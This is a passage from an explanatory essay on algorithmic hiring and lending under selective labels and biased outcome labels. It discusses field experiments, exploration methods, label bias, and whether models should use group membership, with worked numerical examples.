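Over about a year, the program scored some 40,000 new applicants and estimated that roughly 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random draw then guaranteed about half of these 800 an interview. Recruiters screened the other half as usual, so the experiment denied nobody an interview. Neither the applicants nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

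Recruiters chose about half of the candidates the program rated highly on their own. The guarantee raised the share interviewed by 30 percentage points, and these additional people were candidates the program rated highly but the recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill calculated their pass rate by dividing the increase in job offers by the increase in interviews. Every 100 guarantees led to about 30 additional interviews and 11 additional offers, a pass rate of 37%.

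The additional candidates were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer than candidates both the program and the recruiters chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, though the draft's results section gives about 15%. Those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. If productivity follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the workforce to between the 58th and 66th percentiles.

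The people who gained included women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and applicants with no experience or no referral from an employee. They were 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when negotiating pay, so other employers may have overlooked them too. Interviewers rated the program's choices higher for leadership and cultural fit, but not for general aptitude. *A Brave New World of Hiring* reports another field experiment in which an AI assessment also predicted applicants' later employment success better than recruiters did, and suggests that the AI picked up soft skills the recruiters had missed.

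Cowgill's experiment is strong evidence that the program found good candidates whom this company's recruiters would have rejected. It is weaker evidence that noise made this possible, because Cowgill randomized the interviews, not the consistency of the old decisions. Cowgill reports that the largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters had seldom chosen but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts, but the draft's section on the role of noise contains only a heading. The experiment also provides little evidence about applicants the program scored low, because it never overruled a recruiter who wanted to interview one.

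The setting was also favourable because the company was short of engineers and made an offer to anyone who passed. The additional hires therefore did not take jobs from other applicants, as they would have at a firm with a fixed number of vacancies.

### One decision in five by coin toss

Suppose the manager in the original example decides one case in five by tossing a coin and the rest in the usual way. Among every 100 applicants with the same chance of performing well, the coin toss decides 20 cases, and ten of those applicants get the job.

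| Chance of performing well | Hired from A | Hired from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 120 |
| Performed well | 132 | 84 |
| Success rate | 0.66 | 0.70 |

If the manager never tossed a coin, a program trained on the performance of the people hired would predict 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. With the coin tosses, it predicts 0.66 and 0.70, which are closer to each other and to the true rate of 0.5. If the manager tossed a coin in half of all cases, both predictions would be 0.6.

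However, the noise that improves predictions also reduces B's advantage, because it weakens bias reversal. It weakens bias inheritance too. If the firm uses the "accepted and successful" label instead, the coin tosses lower A's score from 0.35 to 0.33 and raise B's from 0.20 to 0.21. The gap narrows but still favours A, and it would close completely only if the manager decided every case by coin toss.

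Noise helps most where prejudice has left no records. When the manager sees only the identical résumés, the firm hires nobody from B. With the coin, it hires 40 people from B, and about 20 of them do well. The resulting prediction of 0.5 is correct because the files contain everything the manager saw.

The firm could do better still by recording which decisions the coin made. In the version with the interview, the coin selects 40 people from each group, spread evenly over the four chances, and half of them succeed. A program trained on these 80 people alone would predict 0.5 for both groups, although with 40 results per group, chance would typically move each measured rate by about eight percentage points. Ordinary noise in decisions isn't labelled, so an engineer can't tell the accidents from the judgements. It also tends to select people who were already near the bar, whereas a coin gives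 everyone the same chance.

### Retraining on the program's own decisions

A program gives the same score to everyone with the same file, and Cowgill warns that this consistency may remove the chance variation that made learning possible. Keeping a recruiter in the process may not preserve that variation. When recruiters in the experiment independently judged applicants the program had chosen, they agreed with the choice in 60% of cases, excluding applicants who had withdrawn, compared with 85% when they knew what the program had chosen.

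New results do correct some of the program's mistakes. In the original example, without coin tosses, retraining lowered B's inflated score from 0.8 to 0.575. Suppose the firm keeps adding results and retraining, with 400 new applicants from each group every time.

| Round | Who gets the 300 jobs | A's score afterwards | B's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 1 | B | 0.700 | 0.575 |
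| 2 | A | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| 3 | A | 0.550 | 0.575 |
| 4 | B | 0.550 | 0.543 |

When the program overrates a group, it hires from that group, and the results of those hires correct the score. Both groups' scores drift down towards the true rate of 0.5.

An underrated group gets no such correction. The smaller firm hired only five people from B, and the chance that no more than two of them will do well is about 6%. If exactly two succeed, B's score is 0.4. The firm gives its next jobs to A, whose score falls from around 0.7 towards 0.5 as more typical applicants join. Because A's score stays above 0.4, the firm hires nobody else from B and never gets the new results that could correct B's score.

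Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted people can leave a program as far from the right model as its design permits. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan, but there are two kinds of applicant, and nine in ten are of the first kind. The program has a single adjustable number, between zero and some maximum, and any value above zero makes it reject the first kind and accept the second. Training on everyone's outcomes would set the number to zero, and the lender would accept everybody. But the accepted people all repay, so training only on their outcomes pushes the number to its maximum and makes the lender as confident as possible in a rule that turns away 90% of good borrowers.

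The example is deliberately extreme, and the program is too simple to learn that both kinds repay, so it shows how large the error can get rather than its usual size. But the example doesn't depend on prejudice or a changing population, so any unlucky start could lead the lender to the same error.

### Exploring on purpose

Computer scientists have long studied a version of this problem called the bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must choose between playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) and trying others to learn more about them (exploration). Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) treat hiring the same way in *Hiring as Exploration*. They compared two programs using records from a Fortune 500 company recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs.

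Both programs started from the same model, which Li and colleagues trained on the 2,617 people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The model estimated the chance that an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The researchers then ran both programs on 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019, retraining them after every 100 applications.

The conventional program, known as supervised learning, picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring program used the score

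estimated chance + 1.96 × exploration bonus.

The bonus is larger for applicants whose recorded features are unusual compared with those in the training data. Uncertainty about an applicant therefore counts in their favor, and the bonus shrinks as the program learns about similar applicants.

A similar rule would lead the small firm to hire from group B again. With two successes out of five, B's estimated success rate is 0.4, but this could easily be wrong. Adding 1.96 times the standard error (a measure of that uncertainty) gives about 0.83. Suppose the firm has now hired 100 people from A and 52 did well. The same calculation gives about 0.62 for A, so the next job goes to someone from B.

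At the company that Li and colleagues studied, the two programs chose very different people.

| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% |

Compared with the recruiters, the conventional program more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of those selected for interview, while the exploring program more than doubled it. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants, well below their share of the exploring program's selections. Both programs also selected a higher share of women than the recruiters did.

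The hiring rates for the programs are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people they chose. Li and colleagues used three methods to work around this. First, among interviewed applicants, they found that high scores from either program predicted a better chance of being hired, but the recruiters' apparent preferences did not. Second, for the figures in the table, they let interviewed applicants stand in for uninterviewed ones with similar files. If recruiters had interviewed one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each one interviewed would count as ten. Third, they used the firm's random assignment of applicants to stricter and more lenient recruiters.

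The stand-in method works only if recruiters did not select on information missing from the files. This condition is more plausible here than in the running example, because these recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers did not. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters also did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no hidden insight into who was promising.

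A greater weakness is that the exploring program could learn only from applicants the firm had interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates but the firm had interviewed only five of them, Li and colleagues could give it only those five results. It would then remain uncertain about theatre graduates, and keep selecting them, for longer than a live program would. If the five were also better than the other 45 in some unrecorded way, the program would overestimate the rest. The 24.3% may therefore partly reflect slow learning. Li and colleagues also point out that gains from the bonus will not last if the applicants who receive it turn out to be weaker.

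The exploring program produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional program, but it still did far better than the firm's recruiters. A hire here is an applicant who satisfied the firm's own interviewers and took the job. The firm had performance ratings for only a small number of the people it hired.

### Fairness over many rounds

A program that explores may accept more people from a neglected group and still be unfair to it. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to control the disparity among all applicants, not only those accepted. Their program predicts the missing outcomes of the people it rejects and includes these predictions when it measures fairness.

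Those predictions can create errors of their own. Suppose a firm wants to know whether A and B contain the same share of good performers. For each group, let r be the share of applicants it rejected and ε the average amount by which it overestimates them. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that

measured gap = true gap + r_A·ε_A − r_B·ε_B.

In the original example, the firm might assume that rejected applicants would have done as well as those hired from the same group. It would then predict 0.7 for A's rejected applicants, when the truth is 0.3, and 0.8 for B's, when the truth is 0.4. Both overestimates are 0.4, but the manager rejected half of A and three-quarters of B. The measured gap between A and B is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.4, or −0.1, so B looks better although the groups are the same. A predictor that is equally wrong about rejected applicants in both groups still distorts the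 comparison if one group is rejected more often.

The proposed program is designed to keep both the measured gap and this error small. It gives each applicant a probability of acceptance instead of a fixed yes or no. During training, it is penalized when the people it rejects differ greatly from those it has accepted so far, and the penalty is heavier for a group that it rejects more often. This leads it to accept some applicants whose outcomes it can't predict with confidence.

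Valdrighi and colleagues tested a new program in a simulation of lending in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Under a program that only maximized its reward, approval rates for creditworthy people differed by 38 percentage points between the two groups. Three programs with limits on disparity still had gaps of 30 to 41 points, because they measured equal opportunity only among accepted borrowers, where the gap is always zero. The new program reduced the gap to three points.

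This reduced the lender's average resources from about 1,625 to 1,246. Since every program started with 1,000, the average gain fell by roughly 60%, from about 625 to 246. A more cautious version, which rejected anyone to whom it gave less than a 25% chance of acceptance, had a gap of five points and resources of 1,326. In a simulation of bail decisions, the original program reduced a different measure of unfairness with almost no loss. In a simulation of school admissions, neither it nor any other program met the fairness target. How much is lost by making decisions fairer depends on the setting, and the researchers chose how people in these simulations would respond to decisions.

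### Objections to accepting people at random

Accepting people at random means making some decisions that look wrong at the time. A bank that lends to doubtful applicants will lose money, and borrowers who default may end up worse off than if it had refused them. A judge who releases defendants at random may endanger other people. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that deploying a program in order to learn may be infeasible when the stakes are this high.

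One reply is to experiment where mistakes do little harm. An unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours, whereas a bad loan can damage someone's finances for years. Cowgill's experiment included only applicants with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer, partly because the company had limited time for extra interviews. But if a program wrongly scores a whole group below 10%, an experiment with this cutoff will not reveal the mistake.

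Another objection is that applicants deserve a decision on their merits. When the manager decided one case in five by coin toss, 30 applicants who would otherwise have been hired were rejected because of the toss, including ten from B. What the firm learns may benefit future applicants, but it doesn't help those 30. Cowgill's experiment avoided this problem by adding interviews instead of reallocating them. A firm with a fixed number of places can't do that, but it could limit the lottery to applicants whose scores are too close to rank with confidence.

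Defenders of randomization can also point out that chance already affects who gets a job. Being rejected by a lottery is no worse for an applicant than being rejected because a recruiter was in a bad mood, and the lottery treats both groups alike and produces usable evidence. Cowgill adds that deliberate methods produce knowledge far more efficiently than accidental noise does. This is a good argument for replacing existing noise with a recorded lottery that affects decisions about as much, but it doesn't justify adding more chance to a process that is already fairly consistent.

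Consent is a harder problem, because the applicants in Cowgill's experiment did not know they were in it. The better defence is that the experiment could only improve an applicant's chance of an interview. Cowgill also notes that firms commonly keep the details of selection from candidates, but a common practice isn't necessarily acceptable.

That defence fails where the decision that produces the data harms the person it is made about. A court learns about defendants by releasing them, so exploration frees more people, though it may put others at risk. But police learn who carries contraband by searching people. An exploration bonus would direct searches towards the kinds of people they had searched least, and random searches would burden many people who had given no grounds for suspicion.

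For such cases, Valdrighi and colleagues offer an alternative that requires no random acceptance. The program uses the real outcomes of accepted people. For each rejected person, it assumes only that the chance of a good outcome lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and it trains against roughly the worst case in that range. This discourages confident predictions about people whose outcomes it has never seen. For a common kind of model, one round of this training stays within a fixed distance of the model that complete data would have produced. That distance is proportional to

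the average of (u − l) over all applicants, counting accepted people as zero.

The firm in the original example rejects 500 of its 800 applicants. If it knows nothing about them, l is 0 and u is 1 for each, and the average is 0.625. If it could narrow every range to a width of 0.2, the average would fall to 0.125. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as a program given every outcome. But Valdrighi and colleagues derive the narrower ranges from the results of people accepted in earlier rounds, and a firm that has never accepted anyone like the applicants in question has no such results.

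## When the recorded outcome is itself prejudiced

In the hiring example, the manager turned away good applicants from group B but fairly judged the work of those who were hired. Bias reversal depends on that fairness. Rambachan and Roth assume that nobody distorts the outcome, and mention that a police officer might do so by fabricating evidence against Black people or ignoring evidence against white people.

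A manager who holds B applicants to a higher bar may also review their performance once they are hired. Prejudice can then affect the records through who gets the job, how the manager rates a given piece of work, and the conditions in which people work. If the manager gives B employees less help, for example, they may do worse, and even a fair review would record their lower performance.

Computer scientists call a distorted outcome measure "label bias". *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines it as a systematic mismatch, differing between groups, between what one wants to predict and the label in the data. Errors that affect both groups alike are less of a problem. If the manager overlooked a tenth of each group's successes, A's rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.63 and B's from 0.8 to 0.72, so B would still rank first.

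Whether speeding is recorded as an offence depends on an officer's judgement. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to measure their speed. Racial and ethnic minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23 to 34% more in fines. A program trained to predict tickets would therefore exaggerate how much minority drivers speed compared with white drivers. The researchers found no evidence that accident or reoffending rates explained the gap, and took this as a sign of animus. It does count against accurate statistical discrimination, but officers' mistaken beliefs about minority drivers could also explain the gap.

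### How much harsh rating cancels B's advantage

Suppose the manager records a share h of B's successes as failures and rates everyone else correctly. The program's prediction for B is then

0.8 × (1 − h).

A's prediction is 0.7, so the two predictions are equal when 0.8(1 − h) = 0.7, which gives h = 12.5%. Of the 100 people hired from B, 80 do well, so the manager only has to mark down ten of them to eliminate B's advantage.

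| Share of B's successes marked as failures (h) | Recorded successes per 100 B hires | Prediction for B | Who gets the 300 new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | B |
| 5% | 76 | 0.76 | B |
| 12.5% | 70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| 25% | 60 | 0.60 | A |
| 37.5% | 50 | 0.50 | A |

For A, the prediction is 0.70 in every row.

In the last row, B's prediction matches the true success rate of B's applicants because the harsh ratings happen to offset the effect of selection. B's applicants still lose every job, because selection still inflates A's score. Leniency towards A can hurt B in a similar way. Of the 200 people hired from A, 60 do badly, and if the manager recorded 20 of those 60 as successes, A's recorded success rate would rise to 0.8.

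Theorem 1 still holds for any fixed h, so a higher bar for B raises B's prediction or leaves it unchanged. But a manager with a stronger dislike of B will probably also rate B more harshly. If h always equaled τ, for instance, the program would predict 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, for B under the manager with a τ of 0.2. It would have predicted 0.7 under an unprejudiced manager, so this is bias inheritance, even though the program predicts performance and trains only on people the firm hired.

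The break-even point also shifts when the firm retrains its program. With fair ratings, retraining moved both groups' scores towards the true rate of 0.5. If the same manager keeps writing the reviews, B's score moves towards 0.5 × (1 − h), which is about 0.44 when h is 12.5%. B's advantage from selection fades but the harsh ratings continue, so even a small h will eventually put B behind. The firm then stops hiring from B and gets no new evidence about the group. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) also describes this trap.

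### Two explanations for the same records

A firm with 70 recorded successes among its 100 B employees can't work out h from that figure. The recorded success rate is the true rate among those hired multiplied by 1 − h. The firm knows neither the true rate nor h, and at least two combinations of them would produce the same record.

| | High bar, harsh ratings | Ordinary bar, fair ratings |
|---|---|---|
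| B applicants with a 0.8 chance | 100 | 50 |
| B applicants with a 0.6 chance | 100 | 50 |
| B applicants with a lower chance | 200 | 300 |
| Manager's bar for B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hired | 100 | 100 |
| Performed well | 80 | 70 |
| Recorded as performing well | 70 | 70 |

In the first history, B's applicants are as good as A's, and the manager is prejudiced in both hiring and rating. In the second, the manager is not prejudiced, but B has fewer strong applicants. Either way, the files contain 400 applicants with the same résumé, of whom 100 were hired, and 70 of those hires were recorded as successes. More records of the same kind would only measure the 70% more precisely. The combination of selection and distorted outcomes is not unusual. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists studies that document it in courts, medicine and the hiring of teachers.

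A fairness test can't rule out this prejudice either. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a firm that scores applicants by their predicted performance reviews, and warns that a model can appear to satisfy a fairness metric when the metric has inherited the bias in the reviews. If the firm used the equal opportunity metric, for instance, it would count employees in group B as qualified only if their manager had acknowledged their success.

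### Fair measurements of unfair conditions

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2016) studied new cashiers at 34 French supermarkets. Time clocks and tills recorded their work, so the measurements did not depend on managers' opinions. A computer set the cashiers' schedules, and they had no say in which managers they worked with. The managers took an Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task that here measured how readily they linked North African names with incompetence.

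When a minority cashier's scheduled manager was one standard deviation more biased on this test, the cashier's chance of being absent rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 1.6%. Minority cashiers also scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. Other cashiers did not do significantly worse under these managers. A survey of the cashiers gave little sign that biased managers treated minority workers badly, but these managers seem to have interacted with them less. Cashiers generally worked faster under managers they had more contact with.

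Overall, minority cashiers served about as many customers as their colleagues, but on days with unbiased managers they served 9% more. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm was setting a higher hiring standard for minority applicants because it expected them to perform worse under its managers. Equal averages could therefore hide both a higher hiring standard and worse working conditions, and a program trained on those averages would score the two groups about equally.

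Few of the managers were unbiased, so the 9% figure comes from a small fraction of days. Whether the averages are wrong is also debatable. They describe how people perform under the chain's current managers, which is what the chain needs to know if it plans to change nothing, but they understate what minority cashiers could do under fairer management. The researchers could detect this only because cashiers worked with several managers, whereas everyone in the running example works for the same one.

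### When another outcome is available

Sometimes the records contain a better outcome measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that selected patients with complex needs for extra care. The program did not use race, and it predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

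The researchers then trained new programs on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

Selective labels can't explain this difference, because the researchers had both outcomes for every patient. The difference can also arise without a prejudiced rater. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors could all have reduced spending on Black patients. Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure too, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

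Employers face a similar choice. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 employees of a North American retail chain whose supervisors rated both their past performance and their future potential. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to receive the top rating for performance, but 28% less likely to receive it for potential. A program trained on the performance ratings would tend to favour women, while one trained on the potential ratings would tend to favour men.

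Women later outperformed men who had received the same potential ratings, so the supervisors had underestimated them. In the summary released with their data, Benson and colleagues (2025) point to stereotyping and supervisors' efforts to retain staff; the earlier paper suggests that supervisors gave higher ratings to men who might otherwise leave. Benson and colleagues also note that if women must meet a higher standard for each promotion, the women at any level will be stronger as a group than the men. This selection effect, which also produces bias reversal, may have contributed to women's higher performance ratings.

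Benson and colleagues calculated that ignoring both potential ratings and gender would nearly eliminate the promotion gap, but that the people promoted would perform less well on average. The ratings were unfair to women but still contained useful information.

### Changing the inputs instead of the outcome

If there is no better outcome to predict, a firm can change the information it gives the program. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this idea on university admissions. They made two versions of each application, one apparently from a man and one apparently from a woman, by changing details such as names and pronouns but not qualifications. They measured a program's bias as the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

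They then proved a formula for how much of a label's distortion the program inherits:

bias with the distorted label = bias with the true label + (average distortion for men − average distortion for women) × shift in apparent gender.

The last term is the average increase in the probability that an applicant is male, judging only from the program's inputs, when the male version of an application replaces the female version. It is 1 if the inputs reveal gender completely and 0 if changing the application leaves the inputs unchanged, in which case the program inherits none of the distortion by this measure. The formula assumes that the distortion depends on gender and nothing else in the application.

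The hiring example gives the same break-even point. The firm's files include each applicant's group, so the shift is 1. With fair ratings, changing an application from B to A lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.7, a bias of −0.1. When h is 12.5%, the manager lowers B's recorded success rate by 0.1 and leaves A's unchanged. The total bias is then −0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.

Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a master's degree in public policy, which admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and then distorted them, adding an average of b points for men and subtracting the same amount for women. They first gave the program text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an AI model uses to represent a document. Although the researchers left out gender as an input, the shift in apparent gender was 0.912. The bias with undistorted scores was −0.67, slightly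 favouring women, so the formula becomes

bias = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

At the largest distortion tested, b = 2.5, the same application would score about 3.9 points higher if the applicant were male rather than female. If the university admitted the top 20% by predicted score, it would take almost no women.

Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the applications did not fully hide the applicants' gender. When comparing a randomly chosen man and woman, a model using embeddings of the edited applications could still identify the man about 81% of the time.

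To remedy this, the researchers replaced the embeddings with a rubric. Working with admissions staff, they chose 396 measures that the staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular subjects, seniority at work and the strength of recommendations. AI models then scored every application on these measures. A program trained on the rubric scores had almost no bias at any level of distortion. It also selected classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores of all the methods they compared.

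The embeddings predicted the distorted scores more accurately than the rubric did, but the rubric was better at predicting the original scores. This fits an earlier result by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, that adding information can make predictions worse when the label is biased. For example, if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than others, a defendant's address may help a program predict rearrest but make it worse at predicting who will commit another crime.

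Isley and colleagues offer another explanation for the bias in Amazon's recruiting tool. Their program showed some bias even with undistorted scores, apparently because the embeddings missed relevant information and the program used signs of gender as a substitute. Amazon's tool might have penalized the word "women's" for a similar reason, even if the company's records contained no prejudice.

The test of the rubric was fairly easy. The researchers' distortion depended on nothing in an application but gender, whereas real prejudice may affect how raters value particular qualities. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it and biased raters mark women down, a program using the rubric could learn to undervalue public service, and so penalize women even without data on their gender. The rubric also had an advantage in predicting the "true" scores, because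 the admissions staff who supplied them had helped to write it. If the staff were wrong about what makes a good student, the rubric could repeat their mistake.

### Checking the ratings

Objective outcomes limit a rater's discretion. Benson and colleagues had detailed sales figures for some of the retail employees, and women outperformed men on those too. But many jobs have no such measure, and even an accurate measurement can reflect unfair treatment, as it did at the French tills.

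Asking several people to rate each employee helps if their errors are independent. Suppose three raters each have a 12.5% chance of marking a successful B employee as a failure, and the firm uses the majority rating. The chance of a wrong result falls to about 4%, and B's predicted success rate rises from 0.70 to about 0.77. If all three mark down the same people, perhaps because they dislike the same accent, the majority is wrong as often as a single rater would be.

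Changing who does the rating does not necessarily solve the problem either. At the retail chain, the gender gap in potential ratings was smaller under female managers, but those managers rated everyone's potential lower, so women were not clearly better off.

A firm can also study the raters themselves. In *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) asked people in the United States and India to grade job interviews and complete questionnaires about their attitudes and how they made decisions. The researchers found systematic differences between graders and concluded that a program could account for some of them if the firm measured the graders' characteristics when training it. This can help when one grader is harsher than another, but comparing graders won't expose a prejudice they all share.

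The most direct check is to have someone trustworthy reassess a random sample of employees. For such a sample to give reliable estimates, the researcher must control the sampling and everyone must have a known chance of selection, according to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026). The method can be imprecise because it ignores the ratings of everyone outside the sample. If the firm reassessed 20 of its 100 B employees, chance would typically move their measured success rate by about nine percentage points, almost as much as the ten-point distortion it was trying to detect. The firm also needs an unprejudiced assessor who can recognize good work, and it may not have one.

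Even a perfect reassessment covers only the people the manager hired. At the break-even point, it would raise B's score from 0.7 back to 0.8, but the true rate among all of B's applicants is 0.5.

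## Whether the model may use group membership

In the running example, the firm's program receives each applicant's group membership as an input. A firm might prefer a group-blind model, which does not. Such a firm may think the law requires this, or that it is the simplest way to keep the old manager's prejudice out.

### One score for everyone

When all the résumés are identical, a group-blind program can't tell any applicant from another, so it pools the 300 people the manager hired. Two-thirds of them came from A and succeeded at a rate of 0.7, and a third came from B and succeeded at a rate of 0.8. Every applicant therefore gets a score of

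(2/3) × 0.7 + (1/3) × 0.8 = 0.733.

Everyone would have scored 0.7 with an unprejudiced manager. Prejudice against B has raised both groups' scores equally, so B no longer has an advantage. B's disadvantage under the other two labels also disappears.

| Label | A's score, group known | B's score, group known | Everyone's score, group-blind | Group-blind score if τ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of those hired | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.733 | 0.70 |
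| Manager's decision | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Accepted and successful | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.35 |

If 800 applicants had the same score and there were 300 jobs, the firm would have to draw lots, and each group would get about 150 jobs. That is fair here because the groups are alike.

The shared score doesn't rise steadily with prejudice, either. If τ were 0.4, the manager would hire nobody from B, and the score based on performance would fall back to 0.70. The program would then score B's applicants entirely on the record of A's employees. More generally, a group-blind model gives people with the same file the same predicted chance of success, whichever group they come from. The firm needs group data to check whether their chances are in fact equal.

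A group-blind firm also cannot use the equal-opportunity correction, which needs a separate cut-off for each group. In the earlier example where every score was right, blindness would have helped B, because the correction created the gap between the groups. But if B's qualified applicants had lower scores than A's, a single cut-off would accept fewer of them, and the firm could not lower the cut-off for B.

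### When the files reveal the group

Real résumés differ, and some differences are clues to group membership. Suppose the files also record which of two colleges each applicant attended. Of the 400 applicants from A, 360 went to North College and 40 to South College. For B, the numbers are reversed. College has nothing to do with performance, and within each group the graduates of both colleges have the same mix of chances.

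The manager hires 180 North graduates from A and 10 from B, who succeed at a combined rate of 0.705. The manager also hires 20 South graduates from A and 90 from B, who succeed at a combined rate of 0.782. A group-blind program trained on performance therefore ranks South graduates higher and gives them all 300 jobs, about 270 of which go to members of B. If the firm trains the program on the manager's decisions instead, North graduates score 0.475 and South graduates 0.275, and about 270 jobs go to members of A. Hiding the group changes little, since the program that used group membership gave all 300 jobs to B when trained on performance and all 300 to A when trained on the manager's decisions.

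If everyone from A had gone to North and everyone from B to South, hiding it would have changed nothing. Rambachan and Roth express this as

E[Y | X, D = 1] = E[Y | X, R, D = 1].

If the recorded features X already reveal the group R, giving the program R adds no information. Rambachan and Roth point out that a program that can infer someone's race can either discriminate against minorities, as people usually worry, or favour them (bias reversal).

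Complete files can reveal a person's race or gender. St George's inferred race from surnames and birthplaces, and the text embeddings that Isley and colleagues tested revealed gender almost completely, though their rubric did not.

When the features only imperfectly reveal a person's group, the effect of prejudice depends on who was turned away because of it. In the college example, 90 of the 100 people the manager turned away out of prejudice were South graduates, as are most members of B. Their absence mainly raised the South score, so B's average score rose by 0.074 and A's by 0.013.

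Rambachan and Roth describe a case with a single two-valued feature in which the larger gain can go to the other group. Suppose that 20 of B's 40 North graduates have a 0.6 chance and the other 20 have a 0.8 chance. Of B's 360 South graduates, 120 have a 0.8 chance and the rest are below 0.5. Raising B's bar from 0.5 to 0.7 now excludes only the 20 North graduates with a 0.6 chance.

| Manager | North score | South score | A's average score | B's average score |
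|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprejudiced | 0.700 | 0.786 | 0.709 | 0.777 |
| Prejudice penalty of 0.2 | 0.710 | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.778 |

Excluding these 20 people raises the score for North graduates, most of whom belong to A. Prejudice against B therefore helps A about nine times as much as it helps B. If the program could use group membership, it would have raised the score of B's North graduates from 0.7 to 0.8 and left A's scores unchanged. Rambachan and Roth note that the same reasoning applies to the other two labels. A firm that hides group membership can't assume it knows which group will benefit.

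### The case for a group-blind model

In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, argues against using group membership. It holds that the right to equal treatment belongs to individuals, and that an employer that adjusts its decisions to help one group disadvantages particular members of other groups, whether or not they ever benefited from prejudice.

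The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, had used an exam to choose which firefighters to consider for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared it would lose a discrimination lawsuit if it used the results, so it threw them out, and candidates who had done well lost their chance. The Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would be liable. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that racial targets tend to have no end date, and that categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" are too broad and arbitrary to show who deserves help.

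There is also a statistical argument for blindness, because a correction that uses group membership depends on how well the firm understands what went wrong, and the firm may not be able to tell that from its records. In the earlier example with weak and strong résumés, the program that knew the group favoured B, and the equal-opportunity correction then favoured A. A group-blind program would score weak résumés at 0.53 and strong ones at 0.64. With the same cut-off of 0.6, it would accept everyone with a strong résumé, and so 60% of qualified applicants from each group.

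Hiding group membership from the program also helps when the manager has rated group B's employees unfairly. If the program can't identify B's members, directly or through clues, it can't learn to mark them down in particular, and the harsh ratings would lower everyone's score instead.

These results depend on the groups being alike, as they are in the example. If different credentials predict success in each group, as with Barocas and Selbst's older and younger employees, a program that can't distinguish the groups will score members of the smaller one largely by the credentials that predict success in the larger.

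### The case for using group data

In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that using race as an input to a program is sometimes the best way to correct for prejudice in its data. Their example is a college that relies on teachers' recommendation letters. If teachers write weaker letters for one racial group than its members deserve, the program needs data on race to detect that these students get better grades than their letters suggest, and to adjust its predictions.

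Suppose that among students with good letters, 60% of A's students and 80% of B's succeed at college. If equal numbers of these students come from A and B, a group-blind program predicts a 70% chance of success for all of them. Suppose also that only A's students get excellent letters, and that 75% of those students succeed. The program then ranks every student with an excellent letter above B's students with good letters, even though B's students are the most likely to succeed.

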